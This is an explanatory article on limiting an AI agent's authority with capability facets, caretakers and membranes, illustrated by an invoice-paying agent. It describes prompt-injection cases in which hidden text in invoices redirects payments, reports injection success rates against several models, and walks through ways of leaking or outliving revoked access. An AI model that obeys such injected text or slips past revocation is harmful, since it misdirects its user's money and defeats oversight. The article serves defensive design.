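# Attenuated capabilities: facets, caveats and macaroons as limits on how authority is used

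## Capabilities, and the difference between reaching a resource and using it

In computer security, a capability is an unforgeable reference or token that names a resource and permits its holder to act on it. The handle a running program holds for an open file is a common example. The idea goes back to a 1966 paper on operating systems by Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn. The better-known alternative is the access list, where the system keeps a list of permitted users for each file and looks up whoever requests access. A capability needs no such lookup, because whoever holds it can use it and can usually pass it on.

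Attenuating a capability means deriving another from it that permits no more than the original. The new capability might allow reading but not writing, for example, or expire on Friday. Inside a program, programmers do this with facets, objects that forward calls to only some of another object's operations. Between services, they use tokens such as macaroons, to which any holder can add conditions. Both techniques predate language-model agents, programs in which a language model chooses which tools to call and what values to pass them. Agent designers have adopted these techniques because users who connect an agent to a mailbox or bank account rarely want to give it full access.

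### Permission and authority

Miller and Shapiro (2003), in *Paradigm Regained*, distinguish permission from authority, which are both commonly called "access". Permission is what a program may do directly to the objects it has access to. Authority is every effect it can cause, directly or through other programs that act for it. Suppose a program called Alice may read the password file on a Unix machine and a program called Bob may not. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has authority to read the file but not permission. Miller (2006), in *Robust Composition*, gives a more serious example, in which Alice writes whatever Bob asks into the file.

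What Bob can do here depends on how Alice behaves, so a table of permissions can't show it. An analyst can assume that every program is hostile and trace every path along which effects could travel. This gives a safe bound, but it leads the analyst to reject many harmless arrangements. The analyst can instead rely on the known behavior of a few small programs and get a tighter bound. All attenuation depends on this second kind of reasoning, because somebody has to trust the program or checking routine that narrows access.

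How much authority a program needs turns out to depend on how its user points at things. Miller and Shapiro compare two Unix commands that copy one file into another:

- `cp foo.txt bar.txt`
- `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`

When a user copies a file with `cp`, the shell (the program that reads the user's commands) passes `cp` two strings. To turn a string into an open file, `cp` must be able to open any file the user might have named, so it needs all of the user's authority over files. If the user instead copies the file by redirecting the input and output of `cat`, the shell opens both files itself and passes `cat` two file descriptors, which are handles for files already open, one for reading and one for writing. `cat` needs nothing else to do the job, although on an ordinary Unix system it still runs with all the user's authority.

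A file descriptor is a capability because it both identifies a file and permits its use. In a system built entirely on such references, a program can obtain one only by starting out with it, creating the object, or receiving it from a program that already has it. An agent that holds the password to a whole mailbox and works out from an English sentence where to send a message is much closer to `cp`, which receives file names as text and opens the files with its user's permissions.

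### Reaching and using

`cat` has little authority in this example, but it can still write anything to `bar.txt`. A plain capability determines which resources its holder can reach, but doesn't restrict what the holder does with them. When Alice passes Bob a reference to a third object, Carol, Bob gets what Miller and Shapiro call "unconditional, full, and perpetual access" to Carol. He can use every operation Carol offers, with any values he likes, for as long as he keeps the reference.

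One example, used in all the later sections, illustrates the difference between reaching a resource and using it. A small firm uses a language-model agent, the assistant, to settle its invoices. The assistant delegates the tedious work of extracting figures from the invoices to a sub-agent, a second model that it calls only for that job.

| Operation | Assistant | Sub-agent |
|---|---|---|
| Read | One invoice folder | The invoices in that folder |
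| Pay | Three approved suppliers, at most €500 per payment and €1,000 per month | Nothing |
| Email | The bookkeeper only | Nobody |

A plain capability to the firm's bank account would let the assistant reach the right account and then empty it. Almost everything the firm cares about in the table concerns how the assistant uses a resource: whom it pays, how much, and whom it writes to. Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, make the same point about email tools, where a permission to send does not specify "*which mail*". The survey *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends that an agent's capability specify not only the resource but also the allowed operation, bounds on the values, an expiry date, any approval the action requires, and whether the holder may delegate.

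Common software for building agents mostly limits which tools a model can reach, not how it uses them. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, audited the public code of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connect models to tools. (The title uses "capability" more loosely than it is used here, to mean a tool made available to the model.) All three let a developer choose which tools the model sees, but by default none checks the values in each call against a policy before running it. LangChain looks up the tool by name, usually checks that the arguments have the right shape, and runs it. The shape check can't tell an attacker's account number from a supplier's, because both have the same shape. In a demonstration with a mock payment system, LangChain's default path accepted a call that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker's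 account. A check against a list of verified accounts refused the same call.

Someone used to capabilities might object, with some reason, that the distinction between reaching a resource and using it is artificial. Miller and Shapiro themselves treat read-only access to a file as plain access to a different object, one that answers only queries. On that view, the firm should give the assistant an object whose only operation is to pay one of three suppliers up to €500, and never the bank account itself. Reaching and using then coincide. But somebody still has to write that object, and the limits hold only if its code is right. The limits on use are now part of the object's behavior, which people can at least inspect.

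### Attenuation as a subset relation

"The same or less" has an exact meaning. Write $R(c)$ for the set of requests that a capability $c$ permits. A capability $c'$ is an attenuation of $c$ when

$$R(c') \subseteq R(c).$$

If we ignore the monthly limit, the assistant's right to pay covers every payment of up to €500 to any of the three suppliers. A child capability to pay only the first supplier, up to €200, covers a subset of those payments. If the child's limit were €600 instead, it would not be a subset, even with fewer suppliers, because it would permit a €550 payment that the parent forbids.

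*DelegateGuard* (2026), a design for agents that delegate to one another, applies the test to each dimension separately. The child's operations, the labels of the data it may handle and its sinks (where it can send data) must each be subsets of the parent's. Its purpose must fall within the parent's purpose, and it must allow fewer further delegations. In the paper's example, an orchestrating agent may read, transform, transmit and delegate confidential contracts, and send results to the user or an internal destination. It can create a formatting agent that only transforms and transmits, and only to the user. If the orchestrating agent tries to add an outside webhook (a web address that receives data automatically) to the formatting agent's sinks, the system rejects the grant before the formatting agent's model has proposed anything.

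In Wei and Xiong's definition, a child grant may only remove permitted effects and may only add obligations and constraints, since each extra condition rules out some requests. The child's validity conditions, such as its time limit, must also imply the parent's. Each grant therefore lies within its parent, and so within every earlier grant in the chain. Wei and Xiong use this to prove, by induction along the chain, that no delegate, however remote, can obtain an effect outside the root grant, the first and widest capability, which the system issues from the user's authorization. The proof assumes that a trusted component verifies every link and can evaluate the actual limits. The component cannot compare the limits of grants whose tokens carry only a label such as "payments".

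Checking whether one limit is narrower than another (⊆) can require information that the limits themselves don't contain. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) points out that "read customer case 123" is narrower than "read all support records" only because of what the words mean. A program can't establish this by comparing the two strings unless it also has a record that case 123 is a support record. For the firm, "pay the stationer" is narrower than "pay approved suppliers" if the stationer is on the list of approved suppliers, so the checker needs that list.

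The €1,000 monthly limit does not fit the definition as it stands. A €400 payment is allowed on the 3rd but forbidden on the 28th if €700 has already been paid out by then, so the rule depends on a running total and cannot be expressed as a fixed set of single requests.

### Confused deputies and injected instructions

Limits on a holder matter even when the holder means no harm. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells the "nearly true" story of a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler had a license to write files in its own directory to record usage statistics. It also wrote debugging output to any file the user named. The firm's billing records were in the same directory, and a user named the billing file for the debugging output. Because the compiler was entitled to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the bills. Hardy explains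 that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the user and its own license, and had no way to specify which one it was using for a given file. With capabilities, the user would have had to supply a capability to the output file, which a user with no right to the billing file could not have done.

A language-model agent can end up in the same position. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) describes an employee who asks an agent for everyone's salary. The employee is not allowed to open the personnel database, but the agent is, and if it answers, it uses its own access on the employee's behalf.

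Prompt injection is worse, because the person who misdirects the deputy need not be a user. That person hides instructions in content that an agent reads, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. An invoice, for example, might contain a notice in white text that the supplier's bank details have changed. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains why the problem has no clean fix. Programmers stopped similar attacks on databases, in which data was treated as commands, by sending data and commands separately. A language model receives both as one stream of text and predicts what comes next, with nothing inside it to distinguish them. David C calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy" and recommends deterministic safeguards, which contain no language model, to limit what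 the whole system can do.

Models have become much harder to fool. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public contest in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Decoder later reported that attacks on browser agents running Anthropic's Opus 5 failed in all 129 of the company's test scenarios. On a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with fifteen tries succeeded 2.0 percent of the time against Opus 5, down from 5.5 percent against Opus 4.8. These rates are low, but anyone can email a firm another invoice at no cost, and the firm may well run a cheaper model. Mellafe Zuvic reports a test of 27 models in which an injected instruction posed as a necessary step of the user's task. Low-cost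 models attempted the forbidden action in 60 percent of trials on average, compared with 19 percent for flagship models.

The check belongs in an enforcement point, a component outside the model that compares each request with the token and allows or refuses it. The limits must also come from outside the model. Mellafe Zuvic argues that letting a model write or widen its own limits makes the scheme circular, because whatever text corrupted the request could also corrupt the limit. Such a check does not depend on why the model went wrong, so it refuses a payment to an unknown account whether the cause was a poisoned invoice or a backdoor planted in training. The check itself must be correct, however. An early prototype of Mellafe Zuvic's checker let through a payment whose amount was "not a number", a special value that passed a simple comparison with the ceiling.

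Wei and Xiong state that such a check prevents text the agent reads from widening the set of permitted effects, but not from influencing which of them the agent produces. Grants reach the enforcement point over a signed channel, separate from everything the agent reads, so a sentence in an invoice that claims new powers has no valid signature and doesn't change what the agent is permitted to do. If the grant permits sending a summary to Alice alone, and an injected "also copy Bob" leads the agent to request that, the enforcement point refuses. If the grant names both Alice and Bob, the injected text can still lead the agent to send the summary to Bob.

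The firm's sub-agent can be exploited in the same way, but indirectly. It has no permission to pay anyone, but the assistant pays what the sub-agent reports, so in Miller and Shapiro's terms it has some authority over the bank account. If an invoice tricks the sub-agent into reading €48 as €480, the assistant requests a payment of €480, and the enforcement point allows it because the supplier is approved and the amount is under €500.

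## Facets: objects that pass on only some operations

Capability programmers limit how a holder can use a resource by placing a small object, called a facet, between the two. The facet keeps a private reference to another object, its target, and passes on only some of the target's operations. Each of the three JavaScript functions below makes a facet that the firm could give its assistant.

```js
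function readOnly(folder) {
  return harden({
    list: () => folder.list(),
    open: (name) => folder.open(name)
  });
}

function sendOnly(mailbox) {
  return harden({
    send: (to, text) => { mailbox.send(to, text); }
  });
}

function payOnly(account, payee) {
  return harden({
    pay: (amount) => { account.pay(payee, amount); }
  });
}

const payStationer = payOnly(account, stationer);
```

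`readOnly` leaves out the folder's operations for adding and deleting files, and `sendOnly` leaves out the mailbox's operations for reading mail. `payOnly` instead fixes one of the values in the call. The firm chooses the payee when it creates `payStationer`, so the assistant can supply only an amount. If a forged invoice gives new bank details for the stationer, the call has no parameter for them. Nobody has to match names the model writes against a list of approved names, which is harder than it looks. The firm could fix the address in `sendOnly` in the same way, so that mail goes only to the bookkeeper, and could add a line to `pay` that refuses amounts over €500.

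`harden` freezes an object and its methods, so a holder can't replace `pay` with something else. The curly braces around the calls in `send` and `pay` discard the return values, which might otherwise give the holder a reference to the mailbox or account itself.

If a facet holds no reference except the one to its target, it can't permit more than the target does. The definition of attenuation applies if we count each call to the facet as the call it makes on the target. Every such call is already in $R(c)$, so the facet permits a subset whatever its code does, and we don't have to compare two sets of limits to check this. A mistake in the code can still pass on operations the facet was meant to withhold, possibly all of them.

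### Facets and permission bits

Many systems restrict a capability by storing a few permission bits with it instead of creating a facet. When a Unix program opens a file for reading, the kernel (the core of the operating system) records that the file descriptor is read-only and blocks writes through it. *Thinking About Capabilities* (Shapiro 2004), a lecture on the research operating system EROS, describes a system that uses both methods. A capability for an object that the kernel implements, such as a page of memory, consists of a type, an identifier and a set of permissions. The kernel can enforce these permissions because it implements the operations they restrict, such as reading and writing a page. A capability for an object that an ordinary program implements has a facet number in place of the permissions. The program's own code determines what that facet accepts, so the kernel can't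 determine whether the object is read-only.

Bits require trust only in the kernel, but they cover just the operations its designers foresaw. No kernel has a bit for "pay the stationer", but a programmer can write that rule as a facet without changing the underlying system. This works even on systems not designed for it. On Unix, as Miller and Shapiro point out, Alice can run a small process that reads requests from a socket (a channel between processes) and carries out the acceptable ones with her permissions. Bob needs permission only to write to the socket.

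A facet protects its target only if the holder can't access the facet's internals. Miller and Shapiro therefore require a language that rules out forged pointers, direct access to another object's private state, and global variables that any program can change. C++ fails because a program can turn an integer into a pointer. Ordinary Java fails too, partly because its reflection facility lets a program ignore the "private" marking on a field. The holder of an append-only log could use reflection to get the underlying text buffer and rewrite the log.

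### A one-way channel

Miller and Shapiro use two facets of a single variable to settle an old dispute about capabilities. Military rules for classified information let people with a lower clearance send information to people with a higher one, but not the reverse. Suppose Cassie wants to enforce this between two programs she doesn't trust, Q with secret clearance and Bond with top-secret clearance. She builds a data diode, which takes its name from the electronic component that lets current flow one way. Miller and Shapiro wrote theirs in a research language called E, and it looks much the same in JavaScript:

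```js
function makeDiode() {
  let value = 0;
  return harden({
    writer: {
      write: (v) => {
        if (!Number.isInteger(v)) throw new TypeError("integers only");
        value = v;
      }
    },
    reader: { read: () => value }
  });
}
```

Cassie gives Q the writer and Bond the reader. She starts both programs herself, from code that comes with no references of its own, so they have no other way to reach each other. Q can store an integer and Bond can read it, but Bond can't send anything back, and Q can't read what it has written.

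In a 1984 paper, Boebert argued that no unmodified capability machine could enforce such a rule. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, retrace the argument. There are two programs, Alice at the lower level and Bob at the higher, and two memory segments, Low and High. The rules allow Alice to read and write Low and to write High. They allow Bob to read and write High and to read Low. The leak takes three steps:

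1. Alice stores her capability to write Low in Low itself.
2. Bob, who may read Low, takes the capability out.
3. Bob reads secrets from High and writes them into Low.

The argument depends on a program being able to put a capability anywhere it can put data, which most capability systems don't allow. KeyKOS, a commercial operating system from the 1980s, for example, keeps data in pages and capabilities in separate containers called nodes. Miller and colleagues therefore grant rights to move data and rights to move capabilities separately, and let only the data rights cross between levels. Bob can then read data from Low but not capabilities, so the second step fails.

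Q could pass the writer in Cassie's diode a capability instead of a number, hoping that Bond would read it and use it to send something back, but the diode's integer check rejects it. On a diagram of references, Q reaches the writer, the writer and the reader share a variable, and Bond reaches the reader. Judging from these connections alone, a capability could travel from Q to Bond, but the diode's dozen lines of code show that it can't. Nobody has to read the code of Q or Bond, however large or hostile it is. Miller and Shapiro leave out covert channels, such as signals that Bond might send by varying how heavily it loads the processor.

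Boebert's argument does hold where capabilities are strings of bits. In password capability systems, for example, anyone who knows a long secret number can use the resource it stands for, unless the designers add further defenses. The integer check doesn't help, because Q can send Bond the secret number through the diode, a piece at a time. In a 2005 mailing-list message, Shapiro extends the point to cryptographic capabilities, which are also data, so a program that can send text can send a signed token.

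### Read-only folders that return writable files

The `readOnly` facet above offers no operation that writes, but its `open` returns whatever the folder returns. If that is a file object with a `write` method, the assistant can still alter the invoices.

Van Cutsem (2026), in *Designing “least-authority” JavaScript apps*, a lecture for programmers, gives a smaller case of the same mistake. A log keeps its messages in an array, and its `read` operation returns that array. Any program that can call `read` can erase the log with `log.read().length = 0`. Van Cutsem's remedy is to return a copy. Copying works for a list of text messages, but a folder contains further folders, so its facet has to wrap each item before returning it:

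```js
function readOnlyTree(folder) {
  return harden({
    list: () => [...folder.list()],
    open: (name) => {
      const item = folder.open(name);
      return item.isFolder ? readOnlyTree(item) : readOnlyFile(item);
    }
  });
}
```

`readOnlyFile` makes a facet that returns only a file's text. The programmer has to remember to wrap the result of every operation that returns a reference. If a colleague later adds a `parent` operation to the facet, which returns a file's folder, and forgets to wrap the result, the whole tree becomes writable again. *Analysing Object-Capability Security* (Murray, 2008) describes a more general remedy, the membrane, which wraps every reference that passes through it.

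Two operating systems built the recursive rule into the kernel. *Security in KeyKOS* (Rajunas, Hardy and colleagues, 1986) explains that KeyKOS, which calls its capabilities keys, already had a "fetch key", which let its holder take keys out of a node but not put any in. But programs build larger structures as trees of nodes, so the holder could fetch an ordinary key to a lower node and use it to change that node. The designers therefore added the "sense key". When a program fetches something with a sense key, the kernel returns the weakest version of it, which is another sense key for a node and a read-only key for a page. EROS, the successor to KeyKOS, does the same with a restriction called "weak". Any capability that a program fetches through a weak one comes back read-only and weak.

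The first capability is weak, and every fetch through a weak capability returns another weak one. By induction, no path through the tree ends in a capability that can write.

KeyKOS uses this when the owner of private data wants to run somebody else's program on it without letting the program leak the data. The system inspects the keys that the program would start with. It accepts sense keys as harmless and doesn't have to examine everything they lead to, because any key obtained through a sense key is restricted in the same way.

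The kernel can give this guarantee only for objects that it implements itself. As Shapiro explained in a 2005 message, EROS doesn't count a capability to send messages to a program as transitively read-only, because the kernel can't determine what the program will do with a message. The program might well store the contents. This is a serious gap for the firm, because programs provide both its bank account and its mailbox, so the limits it places on their use depend on the code of facets.

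Sometimes the right depth is between the top level and the whole tree. *Specifying Attenuation*, a 2017 talk at the programming conference SPLASH, used the example of a facet that lets a program read and change nodes in a web page's document tree only up to a certain height. The speakers outlined a proof that unknown code can't affect nodes beyond that height if it can reach the tree only through such facets.

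### Contracts on capabilities

Even a careful programmer can write a facet that leaks its target. *Declarative Policies for Capability Control* (Dimoulas, Moore and colleagues, 2014) starts with a web page whose two plug-ins, a to-do list and a conference deadline manager, both save data in the browser's local store. The page gives each plug-in a facet of the store that adds that plug-in's fixed prefix to every key, so neither can read the other's entries. To rely on this, the page's author has to trust the facet and any other code that holds the store and deals with the plug-ins, because that code might give them the store itself.

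Dimoulas and colleagues propose attaching to the capability a list of the components that may use it. When the capability crosses from one component to another, a contract at the boundary can add a further list. If the creator's list is $P_0$ and the capability has crossed $n$ such boundaries, component $k$ may use it only if

$$k \in P_0 \cap P_1 \cap \dots \cap P_n.$$

Intersecting one list with another can remove components but never add any, so contracts can only narrow who may use the capability. Dimoulas and colleagues prove that the checks enforce these lists in a small model language.

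In their example, a faulty facet calls the store and returns the result, which is the store itself. (The curly braces in `payOnly` prevent this kind of leak.) If the creator's list names only the facet, the to-do list's attempt to use the store fails, and the error message names the component at fault, which is the to-do list if it received the store under a contract that excluded the to-do list, or the facet if the contract wrongly included the to-do list.

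These lists specify only who may use a capability, so they can't express a limit such as "pay only the stationer". They can catch a leak from a facet but can't replace the facet. They also don't cover indirect influence. The deadline manager shows advertisements from a third party, and a value from the advertising code might determine whether the manager saves something, which would let the advertiser affect the store without using it. To control such influence, Dimoulas and colleagues add a second list, of the components that may influence a capability's use, and a type system that rejects programs that break the rule before they run. In the firm's case, the sub-agent influences every payment by reporting the amounts, so a list that omitted the sub-agent would rule out the whole arrangement.

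### Facets in JavaScript today

JavaScript programmers have a practical reason to use facets, because they assemble applications from hundreds of packages that strangers wrote. Van Cutsem cites GitHub's report that the number of malware advisories it published rose by 69 percent in 2025. In the lecture's main example, one package should only write to a log and another should only read it. Van Cutsem gives the first a facet with `write` and `size` and the second a facet with `read` and `size`. If the reading package is hostile, though, it has other ways to attack:

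- **Replacing a method.** If it has a reference to the log, it can swap `write` for a function that does nothing. JavaScript's built-in `Object.freeze` only partly prevents such tampering, because it leaves the functions themselves open to change. `harden`, which comes from a restricted form of the language called Hardened JavaScript, freezes those as well.
- **Replacing a built-in.** It can change the `push` operation that all arrays share, so that the log silently drops its messages.
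- **Going around the log.** It can load the file-system module and read the application's passwords from disk.

The last two attacks don't involve the log's facets, and only isolating the packages from each other stops them. JavaScript has no standard way to do this, though a proposal called Compartments has reached Stage 1, an early stage of the standards process. A tool called LavaMoat puts each package in its own sandbox and generates a list of what each one needs. In the lecture, the list allows the reading package only the console, so its attempt to load the file-system module fails. MetaMask uses LavaMoat to sandbox plug-ins in its cryptocurrency wallet. A person should still review the generated list, because if a package was already malicious when the list was generated, the tool would also list the access its malicious code uses.

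### What a facet costs

Somebody has to write and trust each facet's code, and even short code can fail when it moves to a new setting. Murray modeled several standard capability patterns in CSP, a mathematical notation for programs that run side by side, and used a checking tool to look for sequences of events that break a stated rule. Only some implementations kept their security properties when Murray moved them from a sequential language to an operating system with concurrent processes. The move strongly affected the sealer-unsealer, a pair of objects that work like a lock and its key.

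A facet must also stay in the path of every call. In KeyKOS, passing control from one program to another took about 200 machine instructions, and a facet that runs as a separate program adds at least one such transfer to each call. That delay hardly matters for an agent whose model takes seconds to choose its next action. A more serious problem is a second route to the target. If the assistant can also read a configuration file that contains the bank password, it can bypass `payStationer` and its limits.

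Facets also make audits harder. Miller and Shapiro discuss a proposal by Karger and Herbert to give a security officer a list of every program with permission to access a compromised object. For the firm's bank account, that list would include the facet but not the assistant, which makes its payments through the facet. To find the assistant, the officer would have to know what the facet does and who holds it. But because every call goes through the facet, the firm can cut off access there later if the facet's author included a switch.

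## Caretakers and membranes: access that can be withdrawn

Programmers call a forwarding object with such a switch a caretaker, or revocable forwarder. It passes every call to its target until somebody switches it off, and then it rejects them all. The firm might switch one off because the bookkeeper has spotted an odd payment, or because the month's invoices are done.

### Two objects and one shared variable

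Redell (1974), in *Naming and Protection in Extendable Operating Systems*, studied how a system could let programs pass capabilities on freely and still take them back later. Programmers now speak of Redell's caretaker, though the thesis treats it as a standard "escape hatch" in existing systems. Miller and Shapiro give a short version in the language E. In JavaScript it looks like this:

```js
function makeCaretaker(target) {
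  let current = target;
  const caretaker = new Proxy(harden({}), {
    get: (_, verb) => (...args) => {
      if (current === null) throw new Error("revoked");
      return current[verb](...args);
    }
  });
  const revoker = harden({ revoke: () => { current = null; } });
  return [caretaker, revoker];
}

const [payStationer2, revoker] = makeCaretaker(payStationer);
```

JavaScript's built-in `Proxy` creates an object that intercepts whatever its holder does with it. The firm gives the assistant `payStationer2` and keeps `revoker`.

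1. The assistant calls `payStationer2.pay(120)`. The caretaker has no `pay` operation of its own, so it takes the name and the argument and makes the same call on `current`, which is the real `payStationer`.
2. The firm calls `revoker.revoke()`, which sets `current` to null.
3. The assistant calls `payStationer2.pay(80)`. The caretaker finds null and throws an error.

The assistant still holds `payStationer2`, and so does anyone it gave a copy to. The firm doesn't have to find the copies, because they all lead to the same caretaker. If the firm wants to cut off one holder and not another, it makes a separate caretaker for each.

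The revoker is also a capability, so the firm can give it to the bookkeeper, who can then stop payments to the stationer without being able to make any. Revocation is final in this version because the caretaker loses its only reference to the target. Miller's later version keeps the reference and flips a true-or-false flag instead, so access can be restored.

Redell found two faults in caretakers. Each use requires an extra call, which may take much longer than the operation itself when the holder is only reading a word of memory. The holder also received a capability to call a program instead of the expected capability to memory, and had to use it differently. A language whose objects can forward any message fixes the second fault, and the extra call hardly matters for payments. Redell's own solution was to build revocation into the system. Capabilities to an object form a family tree, and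 withdrawing a privilege from one of them also withdraws it from all its descendants, as can happen in a chain of agents.

### The dispute over revocation

Long after Redell's thesis, researchers were still writing that capability systems could not revoke access. In 2001, Chander, Dean and Mitchell wrote that in systems built on unforgeable references "delegation is trivial, and revocation is infeasible". The reasoning is that once Alice has passed Bob a reference to Carol, Alice has no list from which to remove Bob's name.

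Miller and Shapiro reply that this argument covers only permission. When Alice uses a caretaker, Bob never has permission to use Carol directly. He has permission to use the caretaker, and he keeps it after Alice revokes his access. A diagram of who holds which reference barely changes, but Bob has lost authority because he can no longer affect Carol. As with the data diode, this is visible only in the caretaker's code.

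Miller and Shapiro are right on the practical question, and they point out that none of the skeptics they knew of had found a flaw in Redell's reasoning. But the skeptics' claim does hold for a bare reference. If the firm gave the assistant the bank account itself in January, the firm can't put a caretaker between them in March. Miller and Shapiro accept that Alice can give Bob revocable access to something new but can't take away rights he already had.

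Redell admitted that the family tree has a similar drawback, since whoever passes on a capability must decide then whether they might want it back. The thesis recommends passing on a revocable capability whenever there is any doubt about the recipient. If the firm decided wrongly, it can still take a drastic step that Redell mentions, which is to copy the object and destroy the original, ending everyone's access at once. For a bank account, that would mean closing it and opening another.

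### From a leak to a membrane

A caretaker never hands out its target, but the target may hand out itself. Miller and Shapiro mention this in a footnote, and in JavaScript it happens at once. Every ordinary object inherits an operation called `valueOf`, which returns the object. Before the firm revokes anything, the assistant can write:

```js
const direct = payStationer2.valueOf();
```

The caretaker forwards the call, and `payStationer` returns a reference to itself, which the assistant stores as `direct`. The firm can't switch off this reference. The assistant can still pay only the stationer, because `direct` refers to the facet, not the account.

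The firm can close this hole with a handwritten caretaker that forwards only `pay`. The invoice folder is harder to handle because it has to return files, and every file the assistant has opened through a caretaker keeps working after the firm revokes the folder.

As with read-only access, the remedy is to wrap every result, here in another caretaker controlled by the same switch. Arguments need the same treatment. If the assistant passes the folder an object, the folder might later call that object and give it a direct reference. A caretaker that wraps references in both directions is called a membrane. Miller's code for one, again put into JavaScript, is hardly longer than the caretaker's:

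```js
const isData = (v) => Object(v) !== v;  // numbers, strings and so on

function makeMembrane(target) {
  let enabled = true;
  function wrap(value) {
    if (isData(value)) return value;
    return new Proxy(harden({}), {
      get: (_, verb) => (...args) => {
        if (!enabled) throw new Error("revoked");
        const wrappedArgs = args.map((a) => wrap(a));
        return wrap(value[verb](...wrappedArgs));
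      }
    });
  }
  const revoker = harden({ revoke: () => { enabled = false; } });
  return [wrap(target), revoker];
}
```

Suppose the firm gives the assistant `folder2`, a folder wrapped this way. The real folder has a `watch` operation, which takes a listener, calls the listener's `notify` whenever an invoice arrives, and returns a subscription that the caller can cancel.

1. The assistant calls `folder2.watch(listener)`. The wrapper checks that `enabled` is true.
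2. On the way in, it wraps `listener` and calls `watch` on the real folder with the wrapped version.
3. On the way out, it wraps the subscription that the folder returns. The assistant receives only the wrapped subscription.
4. An invoice arrives, and the folder calls `notify(file)` on the wrapped listener. That wrapper belongs to the same membrane, so it wraps `file` before passing it to the real listener.
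5. The assistant calls `text()` on the wrapped file. The result is a string, which passes through unchanged.

If the membrane had not wrapped the listener in step 2, the folder would have given the assistant the file itself in step 4. When the firm revokes access, the folder, the subscription and the file all stop working for the assistant at once, and the folder can no longer call the listener. Miller notes that a membrane keeps two objects apart even if both try to stay connected.

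The short version handles only method calls. A complete version must also wrap thrown errors, which can carry references, and should recognize its own wrappers when they come back. Otherwise, a file that the assistant passes back to the folder arrives wrapped twice.

Redell's thesis suggests that when a call returns, it is natural for the system to take back the capabilities the caller lent for it. The firm can likewise lend the sub-agent capabilities for a task and take them back when the task ends.

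```js
const [lentFolder, revoker] = makeMembrane(folder);
try {
  return await subAgent.extractFigures(lentFolder);
} finally {
  revoker.revoke();
}
```

The sub-agent's access to the invoices then lasts as long as the job, and nobody has to remember to end it.

As with facets, the language has to prevent the holder from reaching inside. Terse Systems' *Confining Capabilities*, a guide to a library for the Scala language, notes that Mozilla uses membranes to separate its browser's internal code from the scripts on web pages. Scala runs on the Java virtual machine, where an attacker who can run code has several ways around a membrane. The library therefore offers a "permeable membrane", which works only if the code on the other side cooperates.

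### Races between the check and the call

The JavaScript caretaker checks its variable and starts the call in one uninterrupted step, because JavaScript finishes one piece of code before it starts another. A programmer can easily lose this protection by keeping the switch in another process:

```js
if (await switches.isOn("payments")) {
  await account.pay(stationer, amount);
}
```

This code pauses at the first `await` until the answer arrives. If the firm switches payments off after the answer is sent but before the payment starts, the payment still goes through.

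Murray's models contain this race. Murray first tested a membrane without a switch, in a system where the objects on both sides could do anything the rules allowed. Alice, on one side, never obtained a direct reference to Bob or Carol on the other, whether the objects took turns in a single-threaded language or ran at the same time as processes in an operating system. Murray then added a switch and required the membrane to make no more calls once the revoker had reported success. The membrane met this requirement in the single-threaded language but not in the operating system.

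Stefan and Mitchell, in *Analysing Object-Capability Patterns With Murϕ*, repeated the analysis in 2011 with another tool, which lists every state that a finite model can reach and checks each one against a rule. In their model of a single language, only one message could be in transit at a time. In the model of a distributed system there could be several. Their results for the membrane agreed with Murray's, and they found the same attack on the revocable forwarder, again only where messages could overlap:

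1. Bob calls the forwarder.
2. The forwarder asks a separate flag object whether access is on, and receives the answer "true".
3. Alice switches the flag off and receives confirmation.
4. The forwarder acts on the old answer and passes Bob's call to the target.

They reproduced the attack in working E code, with the target, the switch and the forwarder in three separate processes. Their repair puts the flag and the forwarding into one object, which handles messages to switch and messages to forward one at a time. The tool explored 13,720,000 states of the repaired design without finding a violation.

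The repair doesn't stop a second attack, which Murray hadn't found. Bob floods the network so that Alice's message to revoke arrives late, and he keeps using the target until then. Stefan and Mitchell respond by merging the repaired object with Alice herself, so that revoking no longer requires a message. For the firm, this means keeping the switch in the program that sends payments to the bank, and letting the bookkeeper operate it over a connection that the assistant can't flood.

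Both the attacks and the clean results are limited in scope. The attacks apply where the forwarder and the flag exchange messages that can overlap. Stefan and Mitchell note that the attacks don't extend to the full E language, in which the forwarder can call the flag directly. The clean results come from models with a handful of objects that can't explicitly create new ones. Murray partly made up for this by letting one membrane object stand for all the wrappers it would have created.

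### What the proofs guarantee

A proof can cover attackers of any size. In *Robust and Compositional Verification of Object Capability Patterns*, Swasey, Garg and Dreyer (2017) proved properties of the caretaker and the membrane for a small programming language with functions, mutable memory and threads. They checked every step with the proof assistant Coq.

Their central notion is a "low" value, one from which no code can extract a reference to private memory. A number is low. A pair is low if both of its parts are. A function is low if it returns only low results when it receives low arguments. Let $e$ be the trusted program and $C$ any untrusted program that surrounds it. The main theorem, called robust safety, is then

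$$\{\top\}\; e\; \{x.\ \mathrm{low}(x)\} \;\Longrightarrow\; \text{for every } C, \text{ no assertion fails while } C[e] \text{ runs.}$$

The left side means that $e$, started without any preconditions, can pass only low values to the outside. An assertion is a statement in the trusted code that must be true whenever the program reaches it, such as "the month's payments add up to the ledger total". If the programmer proves the left side, no surrounding program can make an assertion false.

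This assumes that someone has proved the left side for the trusted code, which Swasey and colleagues say is often tedious. It also assumes that the untrusted code starts without any references to memory and that the language gives it no way to forge one. Even then, the untrusted code may cause the program to get stuck. The language is a model much simpler than JavaScript, and Swasey and colleagues mention that Firefox's membrane is considerably more sophisticated than the one they verified.

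Their caretaker, unlike the earlier ones, has a lock. Each call through it takes the lock, checks the switch, runs the wrapped function and releases the lock. Switching the caretaker off requires the same lock, so it waits until any running call has finished. Once the caretaker is off, the trusted code has the resource to itself. It can temporarily break its own rules, for instance while moving money between two accounts, as long as it restores them before switching the caretaker back on. This removes the race within one program, but only one call can run at a time, and a call that never returns would prevent the firm from revoking access.

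For the membrane, they prove that a rule for translating single memory references extends to every kind of value. The interesting case is a function $f$, which the membrane replaces with

$$f' = \mathit{wrap} \circ f \circ \mathit{unwrap}.$$

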